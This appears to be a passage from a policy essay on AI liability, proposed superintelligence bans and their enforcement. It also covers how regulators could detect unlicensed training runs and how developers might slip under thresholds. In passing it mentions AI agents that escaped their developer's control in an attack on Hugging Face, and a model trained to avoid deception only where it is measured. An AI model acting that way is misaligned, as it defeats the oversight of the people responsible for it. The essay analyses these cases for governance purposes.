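Causation limits both approaches. If a terrorist group builds a weapon with a modified version of a model Meta published, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But suppose Chinese laboratories learn from Meta's model, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next model causes a disaster. Weil concedes that no court would hold Meta liable for that disaster, and suggests that open models may need direct regulation.

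Developers might also respond by preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making catastrophe less likely. A company could train a model never to lie in clinical trials but do nothing about deception elsewhere. In the forum discussion *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger. He would make punitive damages depend heavily on how much preventing that kind of accident also reduces the risk of catastrophe. That would be sensible, but the jury would have to estimate one more quantity.

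### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Insurers might refuse to cover frontier AI, since they have no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Weil accepts that a developer should not deploy a model if it can neither find an insurer nor raise enough money from investors to insure itself. Compulsory insurance would then work much like a licence to deploy, issued by a private company. Weil calls it a bit of a hybrid between liability and advance regulation.

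Insurers also have limited reason to guard against the largest disasters, because they pay only up to the policy's maximum. An insurer that has written a $5 billion policy loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $1 trillion. Punitive damages for near misses would help, because insurers could then have to pay for some of that larger risk. However, some states, including California, do not let insurance cover punitive damages, because the wrongdoer is supposed to pay them. In those states, Weil's fourth and fifth steps would conflict with each other unless the legislature made an exception.

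Nuclear power faced the same difficulty in the 1950s. Private insurers could not cover the worst possible accident, and companies would not build reactors without insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited nuclear operators' liability and required them to buy insurance up to that limit.

The system now has two layers. As of 2024, each American reactor site carried $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, whichever plant had the accident. With 95 reactors, the total is

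$0.5 billion + (95 × $0.158 billion) ≈ $15.5 billion

The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more. Each operator has a reason to watch the others, because all of them pay for one company's mistake, and AI developers in a similar pool might watch each other too. But if only five companies shared a pool of the same size, $15.5 billion, each would have to contribute about $3 billion, and the pool would cover only 1.6% of a $1 trillion loss.

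Weil opposes a similar liability cap for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make reactors safe, so the nuclear law could concentrate on paying victims. Nobody has comparable safety rules for AI, so he thinks developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes, which would give them a reason to find better methods. He is probably right about the cap, because it would remove that incentive for the worst outcomes, where it matters most. But a law could require developers to pool their losses without limiting what each of them owes.

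### The civil rules in the 2024 model law

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft combined its permits with almost every form of civil liability. Zvi describes a duty of care, strict liability, lawsuits by private victims and the government, and possible punitive damages. Several developers could be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the misalignment. However, the draft made an exception for "bona fide error", and a court that read this broadly would allow many of the defenses that strict liability is meant to exclude.

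The agency could also make insurance a condition of a permit. Zvi likes the insurance rule and supports liability in principle, but thinks the draft likely goes too far.

### The AI LEAD Act and other bills of 2025 and 2026

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, treats AI systems as products. It has no compute threshold, so it covers a homework chatbot as well as a frontier model. A victim would have to show, as more likely than not, that the developer caused harm through one of four failings:

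- a careless design
- inadequate instructions or warnings
- a product that did not match an express promise about it
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous

The last is a form of strict liability. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could all sue. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered the harm or should have discovered it, and developers could not use contracts to take away that right. States could keep stronger protections, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. The bill would also apply to harm from before it passed, which the National Law Review says could raise concerns about fairness. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, and will lapse in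 January 2027 unless it passes by then.

The bill mainly concerns ordinary products, and its findings cite teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them. It would fit superintelligence less well, because a claimant who alleges a careless design normally has to prove that the developer could have chosen a reasonable, safer one. For superintelligence, there might be no safer design. The bill waives this requirement if the design is "manifestly unreasonable", so the claimant would have to argue that building such a system at all was unreasonable.

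The Future of Life Institute published two model bills for the states in July 2026, neither of which is law. Courts are unsure whether frontier models are products, and the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would settle the question by declaring that they are. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare frontier AI abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole amount, and could then recover a share from the others. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

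This second bill adopts Weil's second step without the fourth and fifth. It requires no insurance and has no special damages for near misses, so it does nothing about the $10 million accident in his example and applies only when the harm is large. Many developers could pay for a $1 billion accident, but victims of the largest catastrophes would be unable to collect the compensation the bill entitles them to. The bill also lets "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue, but no one person suffers harm on the scale of a hundred deaths. A court would probably let each victim claim, but the wording should make this clear.

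A Rhode Island bill from January 2025, the General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, would limit strict liability in another way. A developer could avoid strict liability to a non-user if its model had merely performed worse than its user expected and a person who acted the same way would have committed no crime, negligence or intentional wrong. The developer might therefore avoid strict liability if the model made an innocent calculation error, but not if it defrauded a stranger.

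Other lawmakers want to reduce developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect them from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they had trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

*Simple summary of AI safety laws* points out that the American frontier laws already in force leave damages to existing liability law. The European Union has gone further on ordinary accidents. From 9 December 2026, its revised product liability rules are due to treat software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable for defects even without proof of fault.

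The legal consequences of the July attack on Hugging Face would differ greatly between these proposals. Hugging Face might have a claim for careless design under the AI LEAD Act. The Act's strict liability rule, however, covers defects that exist when a company sells or distributes a product, and one of the two OpenAI models was an unreleased prototype. The Future of Life Institute's second bill would probably not apply, because the damage was too small. Under Weil's system, the attack would be an obvious case for punitive damages, because the harm was limited but the agents had escaped their developer's control.

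### Suing before any harm occurs

No proposal appears to let private citizens sue someone for knowingly developing superintelligence if it has not yet harmed anyone. The AI LEAD Act and the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill both require harm first, and Zvi describes the Center for AI Policy's strict liability proposal as applying "if harm ensues". SB 1047 let the attorney general, but not the public, act on an imminent risk. The British bill and the Sanders–Casar ban rely mainly on prosecutions and official orders.

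Such a claim would be difficult to create in the federal courts, which require a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. A risk of extinction that everyone shares might not qualify, and Congress cannot abolish the requirement by statute. State courts can set their own rules, so a state could allow any resident to ask a judge to stop an unlawful training run, much as citizen suits in American environmental law let private people sue a polluter for breaking its permit.

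The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a centre-left think tank, objects to private enforcement of AI rules because lawyers could bring speculative cases in which nobody was hurt and keep the statutory penalties. A law could avoid much of this by letting citizens seek only a court order, not money. Such a law would work best with a clear compute threshold, because a judge can determine whether a training run exceeds 10^26 FLOP far more easily than whether the result will be superintelligent.

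## Defining superintelligence and proving that a developer knew

To enforce a ban on superintelligence, a prosecutor needs a legal definition of superintelligence and proof of what its builders knew. Both are hard to establish because most of the evidence concerns a system that does not exist yet. A law can define the banned system by the outcome it could cause, by its ability compared with people's, or by its precursors, the resources and skills that lead up to it. Sobel's British bill combines an outcome with precursors, and the Sanders–Casar bill uses all three.

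### A training run of 87 days

Take a company that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed. The run takes

3 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days

On day 50 the company tests the partly trained model. It completes 55 of 100 hacking tasks, whereas the company's previous model completed 15. On a set of AI research tasks, such as designing and running an experiment without help, the score has risen from 10 to 45. An engineer on the training team writes that the run may be illegal and should stop. The message goes to the chief executive, who replies that competitors are close behind, and the run continues to the end.

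### Could it overpower the state?

On day 50, nothing shows directly whether the finished model could "neutralise" or "circumvent" the police and the army, as the British definition requires. Officials could let the model attack copies of government networks, but that would test only part of the definition. In a trial, the witnesses who know most about whether the intelligence services could stop an AI would work for those services. The Crown might have to describe its own weaknesses in court. A judge can hear such evidence in private, but the defence still needs some way to challenge it.

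Whether a model meets the definition could also change even if the model stayed the same. For example, a model might stop meeting it if the government repaired a flaw in the power grid's software.

A company could comply with the wording by keeping dangerous capabilities in separate models. One model might find software flaws, another write persuasive messages and a third make plans, though none could seriously damage national security alone. ControlAI's draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. A court could treat the three models as one such system, but the company would argue that they were separate systems, especially if its customers had connected them.

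A corporate lawyer's objection to outcome-based bans is that companies will tell their in-house counsel to find a way round the final wording. Companies tend to improve only what a regulator measures. If nobody can measure the outcome in advance, counsel can truthfully say that no one has shown the system could overpower anybody.

Some supporters of a ban reply that this approach treats a threat to human survival like a data-protection matter. They argue that if a laboratory announced it was modifying Ebola to spread through the air, officials would ask how it could guarantee containment and would have little patience with clever readings of the statute. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling the materials, and have enforced those controls with sanctions and sometimes military strikes. These supporters think governments should likewise cap training runs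 and control large data centres. They admit that a cap might fail if superintelligence came from better algorithms. After OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in 2024, university researchers took about four months to add similar reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000.

The supporters have a good case about policy but a weaker one about trials. Officials can act against a dangerous laboratory on reasonable suspicion. A criminal court can convict only for what the statute forbids, and courts often resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The outcome definition therefore suits emergency orders better than prison sentences. (Whether such wording is too vague to be constitutional is a separate matter.)

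### Is it better than people at most things?

The Sanders–Casar bill also covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", as quoted by Common Dreams. This definition is easier to test, because the company can compare a partly trained model with people and estimate how much it will improve by day 87.

But somebody must choose the domains. Suppose a tester lists 10 sciences and 12 practical occupations, and the model beats people in every science but in none of the occupations. It is ahead in 10 of 22 domains, fewer than half. If the tester splits each science into three branches, the same model is ahead in 30 of 42 and counts as superintelligence.

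The tester must also choose which people to compare the model with. A typical adult cannot read an X-ray or write a computer program, so a model can beat typical adults in many domains while doing worse than the specialists in each one. The definition leaves the choice of domains and people open, and a developer would naturally pick the ones that suited it. An official list of domains and human comparison groups would fix most of this, though companies could then train their models to do well on that list.

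Developers could also train a model to fall outside the definition. Making it bad at chess, cookery and tax law would cost little in sales and might keep it below the "most" threshold. The developer could later sell the missing skills as add-ons.

In the example, this definition gives the prosecutor almost nothing. Hacking and AI research are only two domains, however sharply the scores have risen.

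### Chips, hacking scores and automated research

Compute provides much better evidence. The run passes the American pause's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on day 3, and the prosecutor could prove it from chip purchases, electricity use and a cloud provider's records, without anyone having to judge the model's intelligence. But a company can stay under a compute cap and still build something dangerous with a better algorithm.

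Tests for precursor skills track the danger more closely, and a developer can run them before the system is finished. With 100 tasks, the margin of error for the difference between two such scores is about 10 points, so a rise from 15 to 20 could be due to chance, while a rise to 55 is far outside the margin. The developer can also influence the results. It usually takes the first measurement, because it has the model, and it can choose easy or hard tasks, train the model to do badly on known tests, or leave out software tools that customers will later add.

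The American bill, now numbered S. 5493, is very broad on this point. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes its definition of a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even internally, a system that shows any one of them. Some earlier press accounts had described the precursors more as warning signs than as grounds for an outright ban.

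The first characteristic on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that this already outlaws the leading laboratories' models, because the sponsors said in September that current models can automate research to build smarter AI. It also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

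Reason leaves open whether that doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, though a doubling is hard to call small. The magazine relies instead on the word "automate", and its reading of that word is less certain. A court could decide that a system automates the process of research only if it does the whole process, and people still do much of that work. Because the penalty is prison, the sponsors should have settled whether partial automation counts.

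Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. However, S. 5493 uses that term once and never defines it, according to Reason. The British draft's test of "material autonomy" would be a better starting point. It depends on whether a person approved the aims and methods before each important stage, though that person could simply rubber-stamp them.

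### What a prosecutor could prove

The same facts would lead to quite different cases in Britain and America if both bills became law, the Home Secretary made the British regulations, the American pause ended, and the company held a federal charter. During the pause, the chip records would be almost enough evidence by themselves.

| | British bill | American bill | If nobody ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
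| Engineer | Probably guilty if she keeps working after her warning | Probably no offence | Easier to defend in Britain |
| Chief executive | Recklessness likely; intention needs more evidence | Reckless breach of the precursor ban likely | Harder in Britain, much harder in America |
| Company | Recklessness, and any breach of the prescribed precautions | Breach of the precursor ban | Depends largely on whether the rules required testing |

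The engineer has behaved best, but she could still be in serious trouble in Britain. The bill's defence for individuals requires her to show that she could not reasonably have known about the offence, and her memo proves that she knew. If she leaves on day 50, she has a reasonable defence for the earlier weeks, when there were no results to alarm her, but if she stays, the memo is evidence for the prosecution. A sensible prosecutor would rather grant her immunity and use her as a witness, which English law allows, but she cannot count on this when she writes the memo.

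She would probably be safe under the American bill. According to Tom's Guide, it would imprison "company decisionmakers", and she is not one of them. General federal law also punishes people who help with a crime, but only if they mean to help it succeed, and a written objection is good evidence that she did not.

The British prosecutor would first argue that the chief executive was reckless. A rise from 15 to 55 is clearly a material improvement in hacking, so the draft presumes a substantial risk. The jury must then decide whether a reasonable person with his knowledge and resources would have carried on, and the draft requires the court to consider any failure to act on warnings or test results. His reply about competitors weakens his defence because it shows that he read the memo and had a commercial reason to ignore it. If the court lets him rebut the presumption, his best defence is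 that the model was still far from being able to defeat any army.

Intention is a different charge, and proving it depends on documents the prosecutor may not have. If the team chose thousands of hacking exercises for the training data to raise the score, the activity was designed to improve a precursor skill. If the hacking ability came from ordinary coding data, the prosecutor would probably fail. A charge of pursuing an accelerant would also need evidence, such as a project plan, that the company wanted the model to do research autonomously.

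In America, the prosecutor could not prove that the executive had built superintelligence, or even tried to. The prosecutor would have a much better chance under the precursor ban. According to Reason, hacking into computers by getting round restrictions is another of the six characteristics, and the penalties cover reckless violations. The test results and the memo show that the executive was aware of the risk. The word "possess" creates a further problem for the company, which would still have the weights even if it stopped training on day 50. Unless the bill has a grace period for reporting and repair, the company would be breaking the law from the moment the model acquired the ability.

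If the chief executive is guilty, the company usually is too. English courts treat a chief executive's state of mind as the company's own. American courts go further and hold a company responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. Some American courts have also combined what different employees knew. If one employee had seen the hacking scores and another knew the legal limit, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew both.

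### If nobody ran the tests

If the company never tests the model, the engineer has no scores to write about, and the chief executive can say he did not know how capable the model was.

The British bill deals with this fairly well, because a person is reckless if they failed to give the risk "due consideration". Ignorance is therefore no defence when a reasonable developer would have checked. But the presumption of risk still depends on an improvement in the model's hacking ability, which the prosecutor would now have to prove. Inspectors could test the model if the weights still existed. The minister can order a company to preserve them, but by then the company may have deleted the partly trained versions that would show when the ability appeared.

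The American case would be weaker if the courts required actual awareness of the risk, as they usually do for recklessness. The prosecutor would need other evidence, such as the rising scores of earlier models or an email advising the executive not to test. The companies' promises to halt development, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes, show that executives knew of a general danger, but not what they knew about a particular model.

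Testing is also expensive if the result is bad. At $2 an hour per chip, the first 50 days cost

100,000 × 24 × 50 × $2 = $240 million

If the company expects a 40% chance of a result that would force it to abandon the run, testing has an expected cost of $96 million. If it would be caught skipping the test half the time, the penalty must exceed $192 million to change its decision. If it would be caught one time in five, the penalty must exceed $480 million. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, which would total only $87 million over the whole run.

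If a law makes it legally risky to have a bad test result but leaves testing optional, companies will run fewer tests or leave them unrecorded. This is true even though they have other reasons to test, such as customers who want to know what they are buying. The precursor ban in S. 5493 seems especially likely to have this effect if the department does not do the testing itself.

### Making ignorance a bad defence

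The obvious remedy is to require developers to test for precursor skills. The British regulations could probably do so, since they must cover the "identification" of related capabilities and may prescribe methods of evaluation, but the draft should plainly order it and does not. A rule could require tests at 10^25 FLOP, at every doubling after that, and at the end of training. In the example, these would fall on about days 3, 6, 12, 23, 46 and 87. The company would have to send every result to the regulator and save a copy of the model each time. Storing the copies would be cheap, because the weights usually fit on a few disks.

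Government testing goes further because officials do not have to rely on what a developer chose to measure. According to the bill's text on congress.wiki, one purpose of Hawley and Blumenthal's programme is to use "comprehensive empirical evaluations" to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. But the programme mainly deals with models approaching release, and the example company was in difficulty by day 50.

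Presumptions can help when a developer has not run tests. If the precautions prescribed under the British draft included testing, a company that skipped a test would be presumed reckless unless some evidence showed it had taken the risk seriously. This rule is fair because the company could have obtained the evidence cheaply. It is better than the draft's presumption of substantial risk, which punishes developers that measured carefully.

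Courts can also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning it. English courts have a similar rule for people who shut their eyes to the obvious. An executive who cancels a hacking test after hearing that the model will probably fail it fits the doctrine well. An executive who never sets up a testing team is harder to convict, because the prosecutor has to prove what the executive believed. The doctrine therefore works best alongside compulsory tests.

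None of this helps if employees learn that writing a warning can get them prosecuted. A bill should give a complete defence to anyone who objects in writing, promptly tells the authority and stops contributing to the dangerous part of the work. Sobel's bill leaves the details of its whistleblowing scheme to regulations, and an internal memo like the engineer's might not qualify for protection. The company also needs some protection if it stops on day 50 and reports the scores, because prosecuting it would teach other companies to keep quiet. The chief executive who reads the scores and carries on should get no protection.

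### Bombs, nerve agents and embryos

Older laws also punish people for making something before it harms anyone. The US Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon without government authority. Since 2004, this offence has carried a minimum sentence of 25 years and a maximum of life, much harsher than the 20-year maximum that Sanders and Casar describe as "similar to existing penalties" for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their figure may come from a separate federal law, which sets a 20-year maximum for helping a nuclear weapons programme run by a foreign terrorist power. Wilful breaches of the Atomic Energy Act's main licensing rules normally carry up to 10 years.

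Nuclear weapons are also far easier to define than superintelligence. An atomic weapon is a device whose principal purpose is to be used as a weapon or to develop one, and no private company has an innocent reason to make it. It requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and analyse. AI chips are the nearest equivalent to these materials, but most of their uses are harmless, and someone can carry a finished model out of the building on a disk.

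Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 is closer to the AI bills because it deals with materials that have ordinary uses. The maximum sentence for developing or possessing a chemical weapon is life imprisonment. A toxic chemical does not count as a weapon if a person has it only for a permitted purpose, such as industry or protection against attack. Courts consider the chemical's type and quantity when deciding whether this exception applies. The Act also requires licences for the most dangerous chemicals, even for permitted purposes.

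Prosecutors can prove purpose from what people write. In 2015 a jury convicted a Liverpool man of attempting to possess a chemical weapon after he ordered ricin online from an FBI agent posing as a seller. The powder was harmless, but his messages showed what he thought he was buying, and he was sentenced to eight years in prison. The chief executive's emails could be used in the same way, but they would prove less, because he wanted a useful product and the danger does not depend on anyone wanting to do harm. For this reason, Sobel's bill rejects good intentions as a defence and needs more exact limits than a chemical weapons law does.

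The AI bills should copy one rule from the 1996 Act. A person accused of possessing a chemical weapon has a defence if they told the authorities as soon as reasonably practicable after first suspecting what it was. Someone who never suspected also has a defence, but only if they had no reason to suspect. A person with grounds for suspicion is therefore better off reporting them than ignoring them.

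The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 combines licensing with criminal offences. Creating a human embryo outside the body without a licence carries up to two years in prison. Keeping one beyond 14 days of development carries up to ten years, because no licence can permit it. Each licensed clinic has a named person responsible for the work. A junior employee who follows instructions has a defence if they reasonably believed that a licence covered the work.

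An AI law could copy this structure, with a modest penalty for training without a licence and a severe one for work that no licence may allow. The engineer would then be safe from liability until she had reason to doubt the licence, and the company could get an official answer before spending its $240 million.

The 14-day limit on embryo research would be much harder to copy. Parliament could adopt it despite disagreement about an embryo's moral status because days are easy to count and embryos of the same age are at roughly the same stage. Two training runs of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, however, can produce very different models. A run of that size in five years will probably produce a much more capable model than it would today, so Parliament would have to keep changing the threshold.

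## Detecting unlicensed training and enforcing the law across borders

A licence requirement or a ban has little effect if officials cannot catch a company that ignores it. They need to know who holds the chips, notice when a large run begins, confirm what the company is training, stop the run if it is unlicensed, and collect evidence for a court. As of 2026, ordinary records help with much of this, but most of the technology for checking what chips are computing is still in development.

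### Finding the chips

The simplest tool is a register of customers. Under ControlAI's British draft, a provider with no reasonable excuse for failing to keep one would face a civil penalty in proportion to the failure. Cloud companies could also check customers' identities as banks do, by asking who owns and controls the company renting the chips. The US Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers in 2024. They make it harder to rent chips under a false name, though a shell company with its paperwork in order might still pass.

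Congress has paid more attention to smuggling. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to check whether anyone has diverted them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to put the act in the annual defence bill along with two other chip bills, but Congress still had to pass the package.

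The mechanism for checking a chip's location could be an inspection, a statement from the company or a location ping. To ping a chip, a trusted server sends it a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer.

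Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes a dispute over whether chip tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Foster is probably right about pings, since timing a reply is simple, but stopping someone with physical access to the chip from extracting its secret key is harder.

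The bill's inspections may be less useful. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee version requires only "periodic" audits, so a company that knows the date could move its chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism is sound, and the Commerce Department could fix this by ordering surprise inspections. A larger limitation for a licensing law is that the bill covers only chips that go to a foreign country or change hands inside one, so it would not help an American authority find an unlicensed cluster in Texas.

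### Noticing a large run

Large clusters use a lot of electricity. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Grid operators and planning officials would know about a site like that long before it opened. But the 3,200 chips that can do 10^25 FLOP in 90 days draw only about 4.5 megawatts, which could pass for a factory's electricity use.

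Electricity records show that a data centre is busy, but not what it is being used for. The load from answering users' questions usually rises and falls with the time of day, while a training run draws power fairly steadily for weeks. A developer could make the difference harder to see by doing both on one site.

Officials could then compare what the chips should have been able to do with what the operator says they did. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, call this compute accounting. Suppose a site has 20,000 H100s and runs them at 40% of peak speed for 90 days:

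8 × 10^18 FLOP per second × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

If the operator can account for 4 × 10^25 FLOP of customers' work, 2.2 × 10^25 is unaccounted for, enough for a run at twice the European threshold. But if the chips ran at 30% of peak, the total was 4.7 × 10^25 and only 0.7 × 10^25 is unaccounted for, which is below the threshold. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of how close to peak performance a cluster can run among the problems researchers still need to solve.

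### Confirming what the company is training

Inspectors must check that a company's declared work is what the company says it is, and that the company is doing no large-scale work it has not declared. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually detect cheating on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but secure ones need new designs |
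| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | In development |
| Sensors | Meters measure power use, and inspectors repeat part of the declared work | In development |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | Available now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Available now |
| Intelligence agencies | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Available now, but outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

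Repeating part of the work is easiest to explain with the 87-day run from the previous section. The developer saves the model 1,000 times, about every two hours, and gives inspectors the data and code. They choose 30 of the intervals at random, repeat the training on their own chips, and see whether they get the same result. If the developer lied about a tenth of the intervals, the chance that all 30 checks miss it is

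0.9^30 ≈ 4%

The checks need 3% of the original computing, or 3,000 H100s for 87 days. At $2 an hour per chip, this costs about $12.5 million, more than the American testing centre's annual budget. Even an honest developer's run does not always repeat exactly, because chips can round numbers in a different order. A dishonest developer might also design data that passes the check. The method cannot find undeclared runs.

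Whistleblowers and interviews could help detect unlicensed training now. A frontier run involves many people, and some of them will probably know if it is illegal. How well these methods work depends on how many people know and how loyal they are, so they would probably work better in a company of thousands than in a secret military project.

### Stopping the run and keeping the evidence

A cluster of 100,000 H100s does about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day at 40% of peak speed, so a three-day delay in stopping a run adds more than 10^25 FLOP. The British draft's suspension notices could work quickly because they do not require a court order first. An order to stop training should also cover saved copies of the model, or the company could move the weights to another cluster and continue training.

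If a company refused to obey, officials could cut the power or tell its cloud provider to close the account. They could also shut down chips remotely if the manufacturer had built in an off switch, but hackers or a hostile government might use it too. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any remote shutdown. The Chip Security Act calls for a way to detect diversion but not for an off switch.

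To prove what happened, officials need purchase records, power data, computer logs and the saved models, as well as people who will explain them. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected in export cases, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. If a training law offered the same share, an employee who exposed a violation could receive $6 million to $18 million from the $60 million minimum fine in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. That might persuade an engineer to report a violation even if they expected never to work in the industry again.

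Under the British draft, the maximum sentence for destroying records is so much lower than for developing superintelligence that an executive who expected a conviction would have good reason to delete the evidence. Nuclear inspectors deal with a similar problem by treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as Baker and colleagues point out. A criminal court could not convict on that basis alone, but a regulator could reasonably stop the run. (How far inspectors may search without a warrant is a constitutional question.)

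### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Lawmakers chose compute partly because they can measure it in advance, but the same number of operations buys more ability every year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a result that took 10^25 FLOP needs, after three years,

10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

At sixfold a year, it needs

10^25 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP

Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, an almost threefold reduction each year. Their range was five to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year. At the rates in Epoch's range, performance that took 10^25 FLOP would take between 6.8 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP three years later, a 25-fold difference. A sixfold yearly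 reduction is a little above that range but close enough to plan for. These rates are also averages, and the compute needed to train a model to hack might fall at a different rate from the compute needed for translation.

Splitting a run between sites also weakens a threshold. Normally all the chips must share their results after every step. For a model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each, the sites would exchange at least 800 gigabytes per step, or 80 gigabytes a second if a step takes ten seconds. Newer methods let each site train alone for perhaps 500 steps before combining results, which cuts the average to 0.16 gigabytes a second. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens across three continents. The run used only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so it does not prove that the method works for frontier-scale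 runs.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers exempting small clusters from monitoring, but warns that companies might combine them for one large run. According to the paper, future chips might help if they can run models but are very inefficient at training them. Current chips made for running models are not limited enough.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs, also saves compute. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of training text for a model with 30 billion parameters:

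Writing the text: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

Training on it: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is 4.9 × 10^24 floating-point operations. This is below the European threshold because the Commission counts the computation the larger model uses to write the training data, but not the computation used to train the larger model itself. The small model may not match the larger one, but it can acquire many of its abilities.

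Developers can also use more compute after training. If a large model reasons for 100,000 tokens before answering instead of 1,000, each answer takes 100 times as many operations and may be much better, but the training compute stays the same. Extra training on problems with checkable answers also improves reasoning, and a law that counts only compute from the main run leaves it out.

### Lower thresholds, tests or rules for companies

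Pistillo and colleagues recommend that any compute threshold come with a way to update it. Lowering the threshold would keep pace with better algorithms, but the law would soon cover many more people. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost of a run at the threshold falls from $14 million at 10^25 FLOP to about $510,000 at 3.7 × 10^23 and $64,000 at 4.6 × 10^22, which a university department could afford. Lawmakers also need to decide whether the threshold should catch models at a particular level of danger, in which case it must fall as algorithms improve, or only the leading models, in which case it must rise as companies build larger clusters.

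Capability tests would catch an efficient or distilled model that uses little compute, but they come too late to decide who needs a licence to train.

Regulating the whole company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would be harder to evade. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI research stays covered whether it splits its runs, distils its models or spends the money on longer reasoning. But company-wide regulation would miss a small team that finds a much cheaper method, and a company might divide itself into several firms unless the law counted their spending together. The best arrangement is probably company-wide duties for the largest developers and capability tests for smaller ones whose models look dangerous.

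### Models that are already public

None of these remedies can recall weights that a developer has already published. Officials could order websites to remove a model, but copies would remain on private computers. Regulating companies that run the model for many customers would be more realistic, since those companies need large computing clusters.

A published model also gives a later developer a head start. A company might download a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and train it further with 5 × 10^24. Its own run is half the European threshold, but the finished model is the product of 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A law that counts only the new training would not cover this model, while a law that counts the total would treat a student who makes a trivial change on a laptop as a frontier developer. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company as the provider of a new model if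 its changes use more than a third of the original compute. Here that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company would still fall below the limit. For models that are already public, a test of what the change has added would work better than any fraction of the original compute.

### Training moved abroad

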